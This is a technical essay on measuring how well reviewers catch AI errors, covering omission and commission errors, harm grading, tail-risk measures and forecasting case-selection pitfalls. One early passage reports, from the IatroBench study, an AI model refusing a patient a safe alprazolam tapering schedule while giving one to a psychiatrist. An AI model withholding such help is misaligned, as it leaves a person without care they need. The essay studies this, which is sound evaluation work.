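In NOHARM, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. The true share may be somewhat lower, since the matching software often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions, though not necessarily the severe ones, involved counselling and follow-up, which an AI model or a doctor may treat as outside the question. The share also depends on the task. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports 36 errors of commission and 10 of omission among 2,160 details in simulated medication histories. A medication history asks for the same details about every drug, which probably makes gaps easier to avoid.

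*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores the two kinds of error on separate scales. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left and cannot find a doctor to prescribe more. Alprazolam is an anti-anxiety drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly, so the patient asks how to reduce the dose safely. In all five of its answers, the AI model Claude Opus warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription, but refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. It gave one every time a psychiatrist asked. The average omission score was 2.0 out of 4 for the patient and 0.2 for the psychiatrist. A reviewer who checked the answers to the patient for false statements would have found little to change.

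Graders can also agree with one another while overlooking omissions. In *IatroBench*, an AI judge gave a score of zero to 477 of the 551 answers in which a more detailed evaluation had found a harmful omission. Two physicians who used the same rubric agreed with the judge at least about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras blames the rubric, which limits the score to 1 whenever a refusal refers the user to help they can actually get. An AI model also did the detailed evaluation, so it's uncertain which scores are closer to the truth. But agreement among graders seems to show only that they read the rubric the same way. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes juries of AI models to grade medical harm at a scale physicians can't match, but jurors using the same rubric would all miss the harms it overlooks.

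An evaluator who grades only what the output contains will give an excellent score to a reviewer who deletes every doubtful line, and even to a blank page. Wu and colleagues scored the option of doing nothing and found that it could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any language model they tested. The evaluator should therefore list what each output ought to contain before anyone reads the output, and count the errors reviewers fix and the errors they introduce separately for omissions and commissions. If the reviewer also uses the list, the experiment will measure the combined effect of the reviewer and the list.

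### Potential harm and disputed answers

To measure review, the evaluator needs to know what harm an error could have done if nobody had caught it. A scale of actual harm would assign a loss of zero to the AI's worst errors whenever reviewers caught them before they did harm. Cooper and colleagues give such near misses their own category. They describe a prescription that told a patient to take a tablet twice a day instead of once, which a pharmacist noticed and corrected. Physicians graded potential harm in NOHARM and in the pilot of visit notes.

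Potential harm is harder to judge because the same error can have different outcomes. A wrong dose might leave 99 patients unharmed and kill the hundredth. Graders would rate almost every medication error as severe if they imagined the worst conceivable outcome, but hardly any if they imagined the most likely one. The instructions should therefore specify which outcome to grade, such as the worst one with at least a 1% chance of happening. The resulting rates describe risk on a chosen set of cases, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading theirs as the rate at which patients would actually be harmed.

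Sometimes experts disagree about whether there is an error at all. Williams notes that the right answer to a legal question can depend on the jurisdiction, the interpretation of existing doctrine and the client's strategy. Even the reference answer in the alprazolam case is open to dispute, because it includes a ten-day schedule that no guideline validates. Every answer Claude Opus gave the psychiatrist included a warning that ten days was unsafe or lacked evidence. NOHARM deals with some disputes by letting experts mark several options as equally acceptable.

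In content moderation, disputes about severity are often about values. *PluriHarms*, a benchmark of how people judge harmful content, collected 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts, chosen partly because people disagree about them. If half the graders consider a post harmless and half consider it a severe threat, an average grade of "moderate" describes nobody's opinion. The severity tiers that platforms use can hide the same split. The two possible mistakes also hurt different people, since leaving up a threat harms its target and removing a harmless post harms its author. It is better to score each reviewer against each group's answers separately than to average the grades. If the same reviewer scores best both times, the dispute doesn't affect the choice of reviewer. If not, the organisation has to decide which group's answers to follow, because more grading won't settle the dispute.

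### How far the result depends on the weights

Once the errors have grades, the evaluator can test whether the choice of reviewer depends on the numbers attached to them. In the running example, Reviewer B overtakes Reviewer A when a severe error has a loss above 128.75. To derive that figure, let *k* be the factor by which the evaluator multiplies the nominal severe loss of 100. The total losses are then:

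- A: 990 × 4 + 10 × 100*k* = 3,960 + 1,000*k*
- B: 998 × 5 + 2 × 100*k* = 4,990 + 200*k*

B has the lower total when 800*k* is greater than 1,030, which means when *k* exceeds 1.2875, or about 1.29. Adding Reviewer C gives these mean losses:

| Loss per severe error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.46 | 5.09 | 5.27 |
| 100 | 4.96 | 5.19 | 5.57 |
| 128.75 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.74 |
| 200 | 5.96 | 5.39 | 6.17 |
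| 1,000 | 13.96 | 6.99 | 10.97 |

B beats C in every row, and would do so at any severe loss above 5, because every output has a loss of at least 5 after either review and B leaves fewer severe errors. More generally, if one reviewer leaves no more errors than another at or above every level of harm, and fewer at or above some level, that reviewer does better under any weights that rise with severity. Checking for this first can make an argument about weights unnecessary.

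The values assigned to small losses matter as much as those assigned to large ones. With severe errors at 100 points, B also wins if each of A's corrections is worth less than about 0.77 points instead of 1. Coarse grades can decide which reviewer wins without anyone noticing. If the evaluator used NOHARM's weights and graded every ordinary error as mild, A would get no credit for its corrections because none would move an error to a lower grade, while B would reduce the total from 1,230 to 1,046.

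Such weights can seem arbitrary. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations for NOHARM and chose 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of AI models stayed nearly the same under neighbouring weights. The rank correlation was 0.95, so about one pair of models in 40 changed order. This is a good reason to trust the ranking, but the weights don't estimate how bad each harm is, so a severe error isn't necessarily 24 times as bad as a mild one. Wu and colleagues also needed the models' results to choose the weights. An evaluator comparing two reviewers should avoid using their results this way, because the same search could find weights that favour either reviewer.

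Counting all errors equally is still a choice of weights, because it sets them to 1, 1 and 1. It would raise the score of the AI answer that missed the vital action from 0.44 to 0.75, yet hardly anyone believes that missing a vital action is no worse than recommending a slightly unnecessary one. This is a good reason not to use a plain count, but it doesn't justify any particular set of unequal weights.

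A test over a range of weights is more useful, provided the range is wide. Gringras weighted each scenario by its clinical urgency and found that three of the study's hypotheses held with and without the weights. But apart from six control scenarios, all the weights were between 2.5 and 4, so weighting could hardly have changed the results much. An evaluator comparing reviewers can publish the number of errors at each grade before and after review, along with the weight at which the ranking changes. A hospital that gives a severe error a weight of 500 would then know to keep B, and one that gives it a weight of 110 would know to keep A.

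## Measures that give weight to the worst errors

After measuring each output's loss before and after review, the evaluator has to summarize thousands of losses in a few numbers. Reviewer A does better than Reviewer B on mean loss, although A left all ten severe errors in place. Several other measures give the worst errors more weight. They differ in what they count, how they respond to small changes and how easily someone can manipulate them.

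### The measures and the running example

The *severe-error rate* is the share of outputs with a loss at or above the severe level, which is 50 in the running example.

A *quantile* measures how severe the harm is at a chosen frequency. The 99% quantile, called *value at risk* in finance, is the smallest loss that at least 99% of outputs do not exceed. A limit on a quantile is also a limit on a rate, as Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) note in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. For example, requiring the 99% quantile to be at most 5 is the same as requiring that no more than 1% of outputs have a loss above 5.

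The *tail average*, also called *conditional value at risk* or *expected shortfall*, is the mean loss over the worst outputs in a set, such as the worst 1%. For 1,000 outputs, the evaluator would average the ten largest losses.

The other two measures are averages over the whole batch. The *mean squared loss* squares each loss before averaging. The *severity-weighted mean* multiplies each loss by a weight that rises with severity. Mean squared loss is the special case where each weight equals the loss itself.

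With *n* outputs, each with a loss *L*, the formulas are:

- severe-error rate = (number of outputs with *L* ≥ 50) / *n*
- quantile at level α = the smallest *z* for which (number of outputs with *L* ≤ *z*) / *n* ≥ α
- tail average over a share *t* = (sum of the *tn* largest losses) / *tn*
- mean squared loss = (sum of *L*²) / *n*
- severity-weighted mean = (sum of *w* × *L*) / *n*

For the severity-weighted mean, the table below uses a weight of 2 for severe errors and 1 for everything else.

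| | AI alone | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 5.95 | 4.96 | 5.19 | 5.57 |
| Severe-error rate | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 99% quantile | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 99.5% quantile | 100 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Worst-1% average | 100 | 100 | 24 | 62 |
| Worst-5% average | 24 | 23.2 | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| Mean squared loss | 124.75 | 115.84 | 44.95 | 84.85 |
| Severity-weighted mean | 6.95 | 5.96 | 5.39 | 6.17 |

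A comes first on the mean and the 99% quantile, and B comes first on every other measure. B's eight rescues don't change the 99% quantile, because 99% of the AI's outputs already had a loss of 5 or less, but they reduce the 99.5% quantile from 100 to 5. C left four fewer severe errors than the AI alone, but neither quantile changes.

Squaring the losses makes a rescue count for much more relative to a small correction. By the mean loss, one of B's rescues is worth 95 of A's small corrections. In squared loss, a rescue prevents 9,975 points and each correction prevents 9, so one rescue is worth about 1,108 corrections. An evaluator who squares losses out of habit accepts that weighting, perhaps without noticing.

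The measures would not conflict like this if losses followed a normal distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) proved in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* that if several investments have normally distributed losses with the same mean, the one with the lowest variance also has the smallest high quantile and tail average. A batch with many losses of 5 and a few of 100 is far from normally distributed, so the evaluator has to choose which measure to use.

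### Calculating the tail average correctly

The worst share of outputs may not be a whole number of them. Sarykalin and colleagues give an example with six equally likely losses, where the tail is the worst 5/12, or two and a half losses. The tail average includes the two largest losses in full and half of the third largest. Dividing by 2.5 gives these losses weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

Ties at the quantile cause a more serious problem if we simply average every loss above it. For B, the 99% quantile is 5 and only two outputs have a larger loss, so this average is 100. It is also 100 for the AI alone, for A and for C, so it doesn't show that reviewers rescued any outputs. Averaging every loss at or above the quantile doesn't work either. Each of B's outputs has a loss of at least 5, so the result is 5.19, the mean of the whole batch.

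The correct figure for B is 24, because the worst 1% consists of the two outputs at 100 and eight of the 998 outputs tied at 5. In general, the tail average is a weighted average of the quantile and the mean of the losses above it:

tail average = λ × quantile + (1 − λ) × mean of losses above the quantile

Here λ = (*F* − α) / (1 − α), where *F* is the share of outputs at or below the quantile. For B, λ is (0.998 − 0.99) / 0.01 = 0.8, and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24. Ties are very common in harm grades, because most outputs on a five-level scale fall on one or two levels. Sorting the losses and averaging exactly the worst ten is the simplest way to avoid the mistake.

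### Why quantiles jump and tail averages do not

The AI's 99% quantile is 5, but its 99.1% quantile is 100. At exactly 99%, any number from 5 up to 100 would separate the best 990 outputs from the worst ten, and 5 is the quantile only because the quantile is defined as the smallest such number. Excel's two percentile functions interpolate between 5 and 100 differently, so one gives a 99% quantile of 5.95 for the AI's losses and the other gives 99.05.

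Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call such instability "distressing" in a measure that people use to manage large sums of money. They trace the difference between the two measures to a formula that calculates the tail average by minimisation:

tail average = the minimum over *c* of [ *c* + (1/*t*) × mean of max(*L* − *c*, 0) ]

*c* is a trial cut-off between the tail and the rest. The formula adds up how far losses exceed *c*, divides the total by the number of outputs in the tail, and adds *c* back. If *c* is correct, the result is the tail average. If *c* is too low, outputs outside the tail add to the excess, and if it is too high, some outputs in the tail count as *c* although their losses are smaller. Either error raises the result, so the minimum is the tail average, and a cut-off that achieves it is the quantile.

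This table gives the value of the expression in brackets for the AI alone, with three cut-offs and three slightly different tail shares:

| Cut-off *c* | Worst 1.1% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.4 | 100 | 110.6 |
| 50 | 95.5 | 100 | 105.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The minimum is at a cut-off of 5 for the worst 1.1% and at 100 for the worst 0.9%. The quantile therefore jumps from 5 to 100 as the tail share falls past 1%, where every cut-off from 5 to 100 does equally well. Over the same range, the tail average rises from 91.4 to 100, which it reaches at 1%, and stays there. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the tail average, which is the minimum value, changes continuously with the tail share for any distribution of losses with a finite mean.

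The tail average changes continuously with the tail share, so choosing 1% instead of 1.1% won't completely change an evaluator's conclusion, whereas with a quantile it can. Larger changes in the share still matter, because B's tail average is 24 for the worst 1% and 43 for the worst 0.5%.

### Coherent measures of risk

Another argument for the tail average starts from the properties that any measure of risk should have. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four in *Coherent Measures of Risk* and called a measure with all of them *coherent*. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's version, a guaranteed loss of 10 has a risk of 10, doubling every loss doubles the risk, and an option that never does worse than another has no higher risk. The fourth property, *subadditivity*, is that the risk of two things together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

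Quantiles lack subadditivity, meaning that the quantile of a combined loss can exceed the sum of the separate quantiles. Suppose a company uses two AI tools, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of causing a loss of 100 on a given day and otherwise causes none. Each tool's 99% quantile is 0, because it causes no loss on 99.2% of days. But the chance that at least one of them causes a loss is about 1.6%, so the 99% quantile of their combined loss is 100. A manager who reported each tool separately could describe both as riskless. The average loss over the worst 1% of days is 80 for each tool and about 101 for the two together, which is less than the sum of 160.

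*Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, responds that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications, so coherence alone is no reason to prefer a more complicated measure. This seems right for many financial losses, but it is less reassuring for AI outputs, where severe errors are rare and there are large gaps between grades, as in the example of the two tools.

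A more familiar measure, the standard deviation, can rise even when all of a reviewer's changes are improvements. Reviewer A reduced the loss on 990 outputs and made none worse, but the standard deviation rose from 9.45 to 9.55 because the losses on ordinary outputs moved further from those on the ten severe errors. The standard deviation is unsuitable as a measure of safety because it measures how spread out the losses are, not how bad they are. Sarykalin and colleagues also distinguish measures of deviation from measures of risk, and note that even the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not a coherent measure of risk.

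### Comparing whole distributions

All these measures summarise the same list of sorted losses. If the evaluator ranks each batch from the smallest loss to the largest, the running example looks like this:

| Position in the ranking | AI alone | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–990 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 991–994 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 995–998 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 999–1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

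The 99% quantile is the loss at position 990, and the 99.5% quantile is the loss at position 995. The worst-1% average covers the last ten positions, and the mean covers all of them. Subtracting one column from another gives the *quantile-by-quantile differences*, which show where in the distribution a reviewer changed the loss. Reviewer A lowers the loss by 1 at the first 990 positions and leaves the last ten unchanged. Reviewer B lowers it by 95 at eight positions, and Reviewer C lowers it by 95 at four.

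Sometimes we can tell from this comparison which reviewer is better without choosing a measure. If one reviewer's losses are no higher than another's at any position and lower at some, the first reviewer's distribution has *first-order stochastic dominance* over the other's. B dominates C, so no weights that rise with severity could put C ahead. All three reviewers dominate the AI alone. No measure in the table of results can put the dominated option ahead, though several show a tie.

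A and B do not dominate each other, since A does better at the first 990 positions and B at the next eight. The evaluator can then calculate the tail average for every possible tail share, from the single worst output to the whole batch. For shares of at least 1%, the formulas are:

- A's tail average = 4 + 0.96/*t*
- B's tail average = 5 + 0.19/*t*

A's tail average is lower than B's only when the tail includes more than 77% of the outputs (*t* > 0.77). When the tail includes 0.2% or less, both averages are 100. B therefore has the advantage for almost any tail share that someone worried about severe errors would choose. A graph of both averages against *t* would show this better than any single tail average.

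### The worst outputs change after review

Review can change which outputs are in the worst 1%. Before C's review, they are the ten with severe errors. Afterwards, they are the two of those ten that C missed, the four that C broke and four ordinary outputs. The tail averages of 100 before review and 62 after it therefore cover different sets of outputs.

This is appropriate for measuring how much risk remains, because a severe error harms the client whether the reviewer or the AI made it. But it doesn't show how the reviewer reached the result. A reviewer who fixed four of the ten severe errors and broke nothing would also leave six, and every figure in the table of results would be identical to C's. The organisation could improve C's work just by stopping C from altering sound outputs, while the other reviewer needs help to notice more errors. Only the before-and-after table, which counts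 rescues and reviewer-made errors, shows this difference.

The problem remains if the evaluator follows a fixed set of outputs. On the ten outputs where the AI made severe errors, the average loss after review is 24 with both B and C because this average, like the rescue rate, leaves out the four outputs that C broke. If the evaluator instead follows the six outputs with severe errors after C's review, C appears only to do harm, since their average loss rises from about 37 before review to 100 afterwards. Selecting forecasts by how extreme the outcome was causes a related problem, which needs its own scoring methods.

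### How each measure can fail

The severe-error rate changes only when a loss crosses the threshold. Reducing ten losses from 51 to 49 lowers the rate from 1% to zero but prevents only 20 points of loss, while reducing ten losses from 1,000 to 51 prevents 9,490 points and leaves the rate unchanged. If the organisation rewards reviewers for a low rate, they have a reason to concentrate on borderline cases and neglect the worst ones. Reporting the rate at several levels of harm makes such neglect harder to hide.

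A quantile also doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. B's 99.5% quantile would still be 5 if the two remaining severe errors had a loss of a million each. Sarykalin and colleagues give an example from finance. Someone who sells "naked" options, with no offsetting investment, has a very small chance of an extremely high loss, and value at risk may not reflect it.

A measure that disregards extreme losses may perform better than one that depends on them when those losses are poorly modeled, and quantile estimates are more stable than estimates of tail averages. In human review, the severity figure is often the weak point. If graders can tell that an error is severe but not whether its loss is 100 or 1,000, a tail average will mostly reflect their guesses, and the severe-error rate is probably more trustworthy.

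Mean squared loss depends even more on the largest loss. Suppose that one of the two severe errors B missed had a loss of 1,000. The mean squared loss would be 1,114.75 for the AI alone and 1,034.95 with B, so B's eight rescues would reduce it by only 7% instead of 64%. A reviewer who fixed only that error would reduce it to 114.78, about a ninth of the figure with B. The ordinary means would be close, at 5.86 with this reviewer and 6.09 with B. If the loss of 1,000 is accurate, this reviewer did prevent more harm than B, but the comparison would depend almost entirely on one output.

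Squaring the grades also assumes that they measure amounts of harm. On a scale from 0 to 5, squaring makes a grade of 5 count 25 times as much as a grade of 1. If the grades only put errors in order, nothing justifies that ratio. With a severity-weighted mean, someone at least has to state the weights.

An evaluator who sees the results first can pick a convenient tail share as easily as convenient weights. Someone who wanted to praise C could report that the worst-1% average fell by 38%, while a critic could report that the worst-0.5% average didn't fall at all, and both would be correct. Fixing the tail share before examining the data, as with the severe level, prevents this. Finance commonly uses the worst 10%, 5% or 1%. For review, it makes sense to choose a share somewhat larger than the AI's expected severe-error rate. If the share is too small, severe errors fill the whole tail both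 before and after review, and removing some may not change the average.

Adding trivial outputs to the batch can also lower the measured loss. If the AI produced another 1,000 trivial outputs with no loss, the worst 1% would contain twenty outputs instead of ten, and the tail average would fall from 100 to 52.5 without any review. The severe-error rate and the mean would halve. A comparison of two reviewers is therefore fair only if they review the same outputs, or random samples from the same stream.

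### When squared and absolute errors disagree

In the running example, A has the lower mean loss, but B has the lower mean squared loss. A similar disagreement appears in forecasting, where the loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. In *Post-Training Corrections for Improved Time-Series Forecasting*, Cherkaoui, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) applied automated corrections to the forecasts of trained models, such as rescaling the peaks or adding a trend. They selected the corrections that most reduced the mean squared error on separate validation data.

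On one test dataset of hourly records from the electricity system, correcting the forecasts improved the mean squared error and the measures derived from it, but slightly worsened the mean absolute error and two percentage measures. This is probably because the corrections reduced some large errors while slightly increasing many others. Cherkaoui and colleagues conclude that the measure used to choose corrections should match the purpose of the forecasts.

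Measures can also disagree about whether human corrections help. In *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, Davydenko and Fildes (2013) studied a European manufacturer of household and personal care products, where experts had adjusted 4,779 statistical forecasts of monthly demand. The adjustments lowered the median percentage error from 25.0% to 20.0% but raised the mean from 47.9% to 56.9%. These figures could mean that the experts improved the typical forecast but made the worst ones much worse.

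Davydenko and Fildes warn against that reading. A forecast of 30 units for a product that sells 10 has an error of 200% but is wrong by only 20 units. The largest percentage errors came mainly from months with low demand, so they weren't necessarily the most harmful. Davydenko and Fildes instead compared the absolute errors before and after adjustment for each product, and combined the ratios with a geometric mean. By this measure, the experts reduced the error by about 10% on average. The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the number of units, so it would be the wrong measure for a medicine that must never run out.

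The median would not have settled the matter either, because it can improve while the most damaging errors remain. Measures that reduce the influence of large errors can even reverse the ranking of two methods. Davydenko and Fildes simulated a forecasting method that was usually close but occasionally very wrong, and compared it with a steadier one. The erratic method had a 10% higher root mean squared error but a 24% lower geometric mean error. It therefore ranked better on the geometric mean, although someone worried about disasters would want the steadier method.

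No measure of the tail can correct a loss that assigns the largest values to the wrong errors. Before comparing tail averages, the evaluator should read the outputs with the largest losses and check that they are the ones that would do the most harm.

### Which measures to report

If graders can only say whether an error is severe, the evaluator should use the severe-error rate. In the running example, where every severe error has the same loss, the tail average adds little to that rate. The tail average is more useful when severe errors differ greatly in size and their losses can be measured fairly reliably, as with money lost or hours wasted. It also needs enough outputs. A worst-1% average from 1,000 outputs uses only ten losses, so it should be reported with a confidence interval.

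A quantile suits a service commitment, such as correcting 99% of wrong invoices within two days, when the organisation has already decided how often it will tolerate failure. It is a poor choice for comparing reviewers when severe errors are rare. Mean squared loss is reasonable for forecasts if there is evidence that the harm from an error grows with the square of its size. When the organisation knows how many minor errors are as bad as one severe error, a severity-weighted mean is enough to rank the reviewers.

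Most organisations don't know that rate of exchange, so they should report the mean and a tail measure together. The mean alone would lead them to choose A. A tail measure alone could favour a reviewer so cautious that every output arrives late and full of warnings. If this reviewer fixed all ten severe errors but left every output with a loss of 20, the severe-error rate would be zero and the worst-1% average would be 20, both better than B's. But the mean loss would also be 20, nearly four times B's and more than three times that of the AI alone.

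Choosing B over A raises the mean loss by 0.23 and lowers the worst-1% average by 76. If the organisation combines the two measures into a weighted average, B has the lower total whenever the worst-1% average receives more than about 0.3% of the weight. A manager may not know the right weight, but can probably say whether it is more than 0.3%.

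## Choosing cases without favouring the reviewer: lessons from forecasting

A measure that gives severe errors a sensible weight can still mislead if the evaluator applies it to the wrong cases. Testing reviewers only on the AI's worst failures, as is natural after something goes wrong, favours reviewers who change a lot, because changing a wrong answer can do good and seldom does further harm.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer reverses 20% of the decisions at random. On average, this corrects 20 of the wrong decisions and breaks 1,980 of the right ones.

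| Cases examined | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's 100 wrong decisions | 100 | 80 |
| The AI's 9,900 right decisions | 0 | 1,980 |
| All 10,000 decisions | 100 | 2,060 |

An evaluator who examined only the AI's failures would report that review prevented a fifth of them, even though review raised the overall error rate from 1% to 20.6%. A reviewer who reversed every decision would have a rescue rate of 100%.

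An organisation makes this mistake when it judges its reviewers from complaints or incident reports about the AI. It can use those cases to learn why reviewers miss errors, but not how often they break sound outputs. Weather and economic forecasters have studied a less obvious version of the problem, in which the evaluator selects cases by their extreme outcomes rather than by the AI's mistakes.

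### Why extreme outcomes favour exaggeration

Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and nobody has any further information about them. The AI always forecasts 0, and the reviewer always adds 1. Over all cases, the reviewer doubles the mean squared error from 1 to 2. But on the 2.3% of cases where the outcome is above 2, the mean squared error falls from about 5.75 to 2.00. The reviewer therefore seems to have removed almost two-thirds of the error on the cases that matter most, despite knowing nothing that the AI doesn't.

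A short formula explains the reversal. If a reviewer adds *d* to every forecast, and the outcomes exceed the AI's forecasts by *m* on average, then:

reduction in mean squared error = 2*dm* − *d*² = *d*(2*m* − *d*)

Over all cases, *m* is 0 and *d* is 1, so the reduction in mean squared error is −1, meaning that the reviewer increases the error. When the evaluator keeps only outcomes above 2, *m* becomes about 2.37 and the reduction becomes 3.75, purely because of how the cases were chosen. On outcomes below −2, the same reviewer would raise the mean squared error from 5.75 to 11.49.

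In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", and a skilled forecaster who doesn't exaggerate will look incompetent. The paper's examples include the Italian seismologists convicted of manslaughter for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

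The dilemma also affects forecasters who have real information. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, one-third of the variance in outcomes is predictable, and two forecasters know the predictable part. The "perfect" forecaster forecasts it, while the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. When the outcome is 3, the perfect forecast is only 1 on average, because most of what made the outcome extreme was luck.

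### Selection rules that a reviewer can exploit

Selecting cases by extreme forecast instead of extreme outcome doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency with two forecasting systems. System A is automated, and System B receives A's rainfall forecast before issuing its own, as a reviewer would. To find out whether B is better at predicting heavy rain, the agency compares their squared errors on selected hours.

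- If it selects hours when at least 20 mm of rain fell, B should always forecast the amount it would expect if heavy rain were certain.
- If it selects hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, B can forecast exactly 20 whenever it expects 20 to score better than A's figure. This brings cases that favour B into the comparison.
- If it selects hours that meet either of these conditions, B can still use the second trick, and otherwise should forecast 19.9, since the hour will count only if heavy rain falls.
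- If it selects hours when A forecast at least 20 mm, B has no influence over the selection and does best by giving its honest forecast.

Under the last rule, A's developers could avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. This is unlikely to matter when an organisation tests review of an AI it has already bought. A bigger drawback is that the rule excludes every hour when heavy rain fell but A didn't forecast it, and B might be most useful then.

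### Scores that emphasise extremes

A better solution is to keep all the cases and change the score. A *scoring function* S(*x*, *y*) gives the penalty for forecasting *x* when the outcome is *y*. It is *consistent* for a quantity, such as the mean, if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting that quantity as they believe it to be. For the mean, this condition is:

expected S(mean, *Y*) ≤ expected S(*x*, *Y*), for every forecast *x*

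Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median, so the evaluator has to tell forecasters which quantity to report. The documentation of `scores`, a Python package for checking forecasts, gives the example of an agency that requests the wind speed with a 90% chance of not being exceeded, but grades the answers by absolute error. Forecasters who follow the instructions will score worse than those who report the median.

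Selecting extreme outcomes destroys this consistency, but weighting the score can preserve it. For forecasters who state a full probability distribution, Taggart credits a 2011 paper by Gneiting and Ranjan with a suitable *threshold-weighted score*:

score = ∫ *w*(*z*) × (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the outcome *y* was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the squared difference between the two over every level *z*, with a weight *w* that emphasises the levels of interest. Suppose the AI in the second example states the correct distribution and the reviewer moves all of it up by 1. The AI then correctly puts the chance of an outcome above 2 at 2.3%, and the reviewer puts it at 15.9%. If only levels above 2 count, the average score is about 0.008 for the AI and 0.014 for the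 reviewer (lower is better).

Many forecasts are single numbers, and Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to adapt the existing methods to them. Taggart found one. To emphasise outcomes at or above a threshold *a*, the squared error becomes:

S(*x*, *y*) = (*y* − *a*)² × 1{*y* ≥ *a*} − (*x* − *a*)² × 1{*x* ≥ *a*} − 2(*y* − *x*)(*x* − *a*) × 1{*x* ≥ *a*}

With a threshold of 2, the forecasts of 0 and 1 are both too low for the second and third terms to apply. Each receives a penalty of (*y* − 2)² when the outcome is at least 2, and no penalty otherwise. They therefore tie on every case. A third reviewer, who always forecasts 3, shows what happens to someone who cries wolf:

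| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, outcomes above 2 | Threshold-weighted score, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (AI) | 1.00 | 5.75 | 0.006 |
| Always 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.006 |
| Always 3 | 10.00 | 0.51 | 5.01 |

The tie is easier to understand by considering the people who use the forecast. The documentation of scores mentions a stadium manager who closes the roof if the forecast is above 35°C. Other users act at other levels, and each makes the wrong decision when their level lies between the forecast and the outcome. Squared error adds up the penalties for these wrong decisions over every possible level, where each penalty is twice the distance between the level and the outcome. Taggart's version counts only the levels above the threshold. With a threshold of 2, forecasts of 0 and 1 tie because nobody whose level is counted would act on either. If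 the forecast is 3 and the outcome is 0, everyone whose level is between 2 and 3 acts needlessly, and the total penalty is 3² − 2² = 5.

The reviewer who adds 1 ties on this score but still does harm. The ordinary mean squared error doubles, so anyone who acts at a level between 0 and 1 is worse off, and the organisation has paid for a review that prevented no disasters. Reporting both scores therefore makes sense.

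Squared error also penalises forecasts that are too high and too low equally, which may not suit someone who fears a missed disaster more than a false alarm. That person can ask for a high quantile instead of the mean. For the 90% quantile, the usual consistent score gives a penalty of 0.9 for each unit the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each unit it is too high. To emphasise values above *a*, the evaluator replaces any forecast or outcome below *a* with *a* before calculating the score.

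These scores require a number or a probability, so an evaluator can't use them to grade a visit note or a brief. The evaluator has to rely on choosing the cases properly instead.

### Grouping cases by what people knew beforehand

Evaluators can safely examine part of the data if they choose it using only information that existed before the outcome. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast. If a forecaster reports the mean correctly, the outcomes in cases with a forecast of 3 will average 3. Grouping by outcome doesn't guarantee this match, even for a perfect forecaster, as their simulation showed.

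Grouping cases by how much the reviewer changed the AI's output is particularly useful, because it shows what reviewers do when they disagree with the AI. In the yes-or-no example, the evaluator would examine the 2,000 decisions that the reviewer reversed and find that only 20 reversals were right. In the second example, the reviewer changes every forecast by the same amount, so the group includes every case and the harm is obvious.

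The number of words edited in a document is a poor guide to the size of the change. Deleting "as needed" from a prescription removes only two words, while rewriting a greeting may change twenty. Someone could instead classify each edit by what it alters, such as a dose, a diagnosis or the tone, without knowing whether the edit was right. For Reviewer C in the running example, this method would identify 12 large changes: the eight rescues and the four reviewer-made errors. If a second person checked only those 12 of the 1,000 outputs, the organisation could prevent four of the six remaining severe errors.

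Reviewers control the size of their own changes, so if they know that only large changes count, they may make a small change when they are unsure. Taggart's System B exploited a similar opening. The evaluator should therefore report every group, including the unchanged outputs, so that the groups add up to the total. The results also apply only to the changes that reviewers chose to make. If large changes work well because reviewers save them for obvious mistakes, telling reviewers to make more of them could make the outputs worse.

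### Large and small changes to temperature forecasts

Forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center start from computer forecasts and adjust them. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues grouped the forecasters' changes to maximum temperature by size, using forecasts for four to seven days ahead in 2012. The starting point was a statistical forecast based on a single US weather model. Small changes were common and improved on the computer forecast by about 5%. Changes of more than 8°F were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and improved on the computer forecast by nearly 15%.

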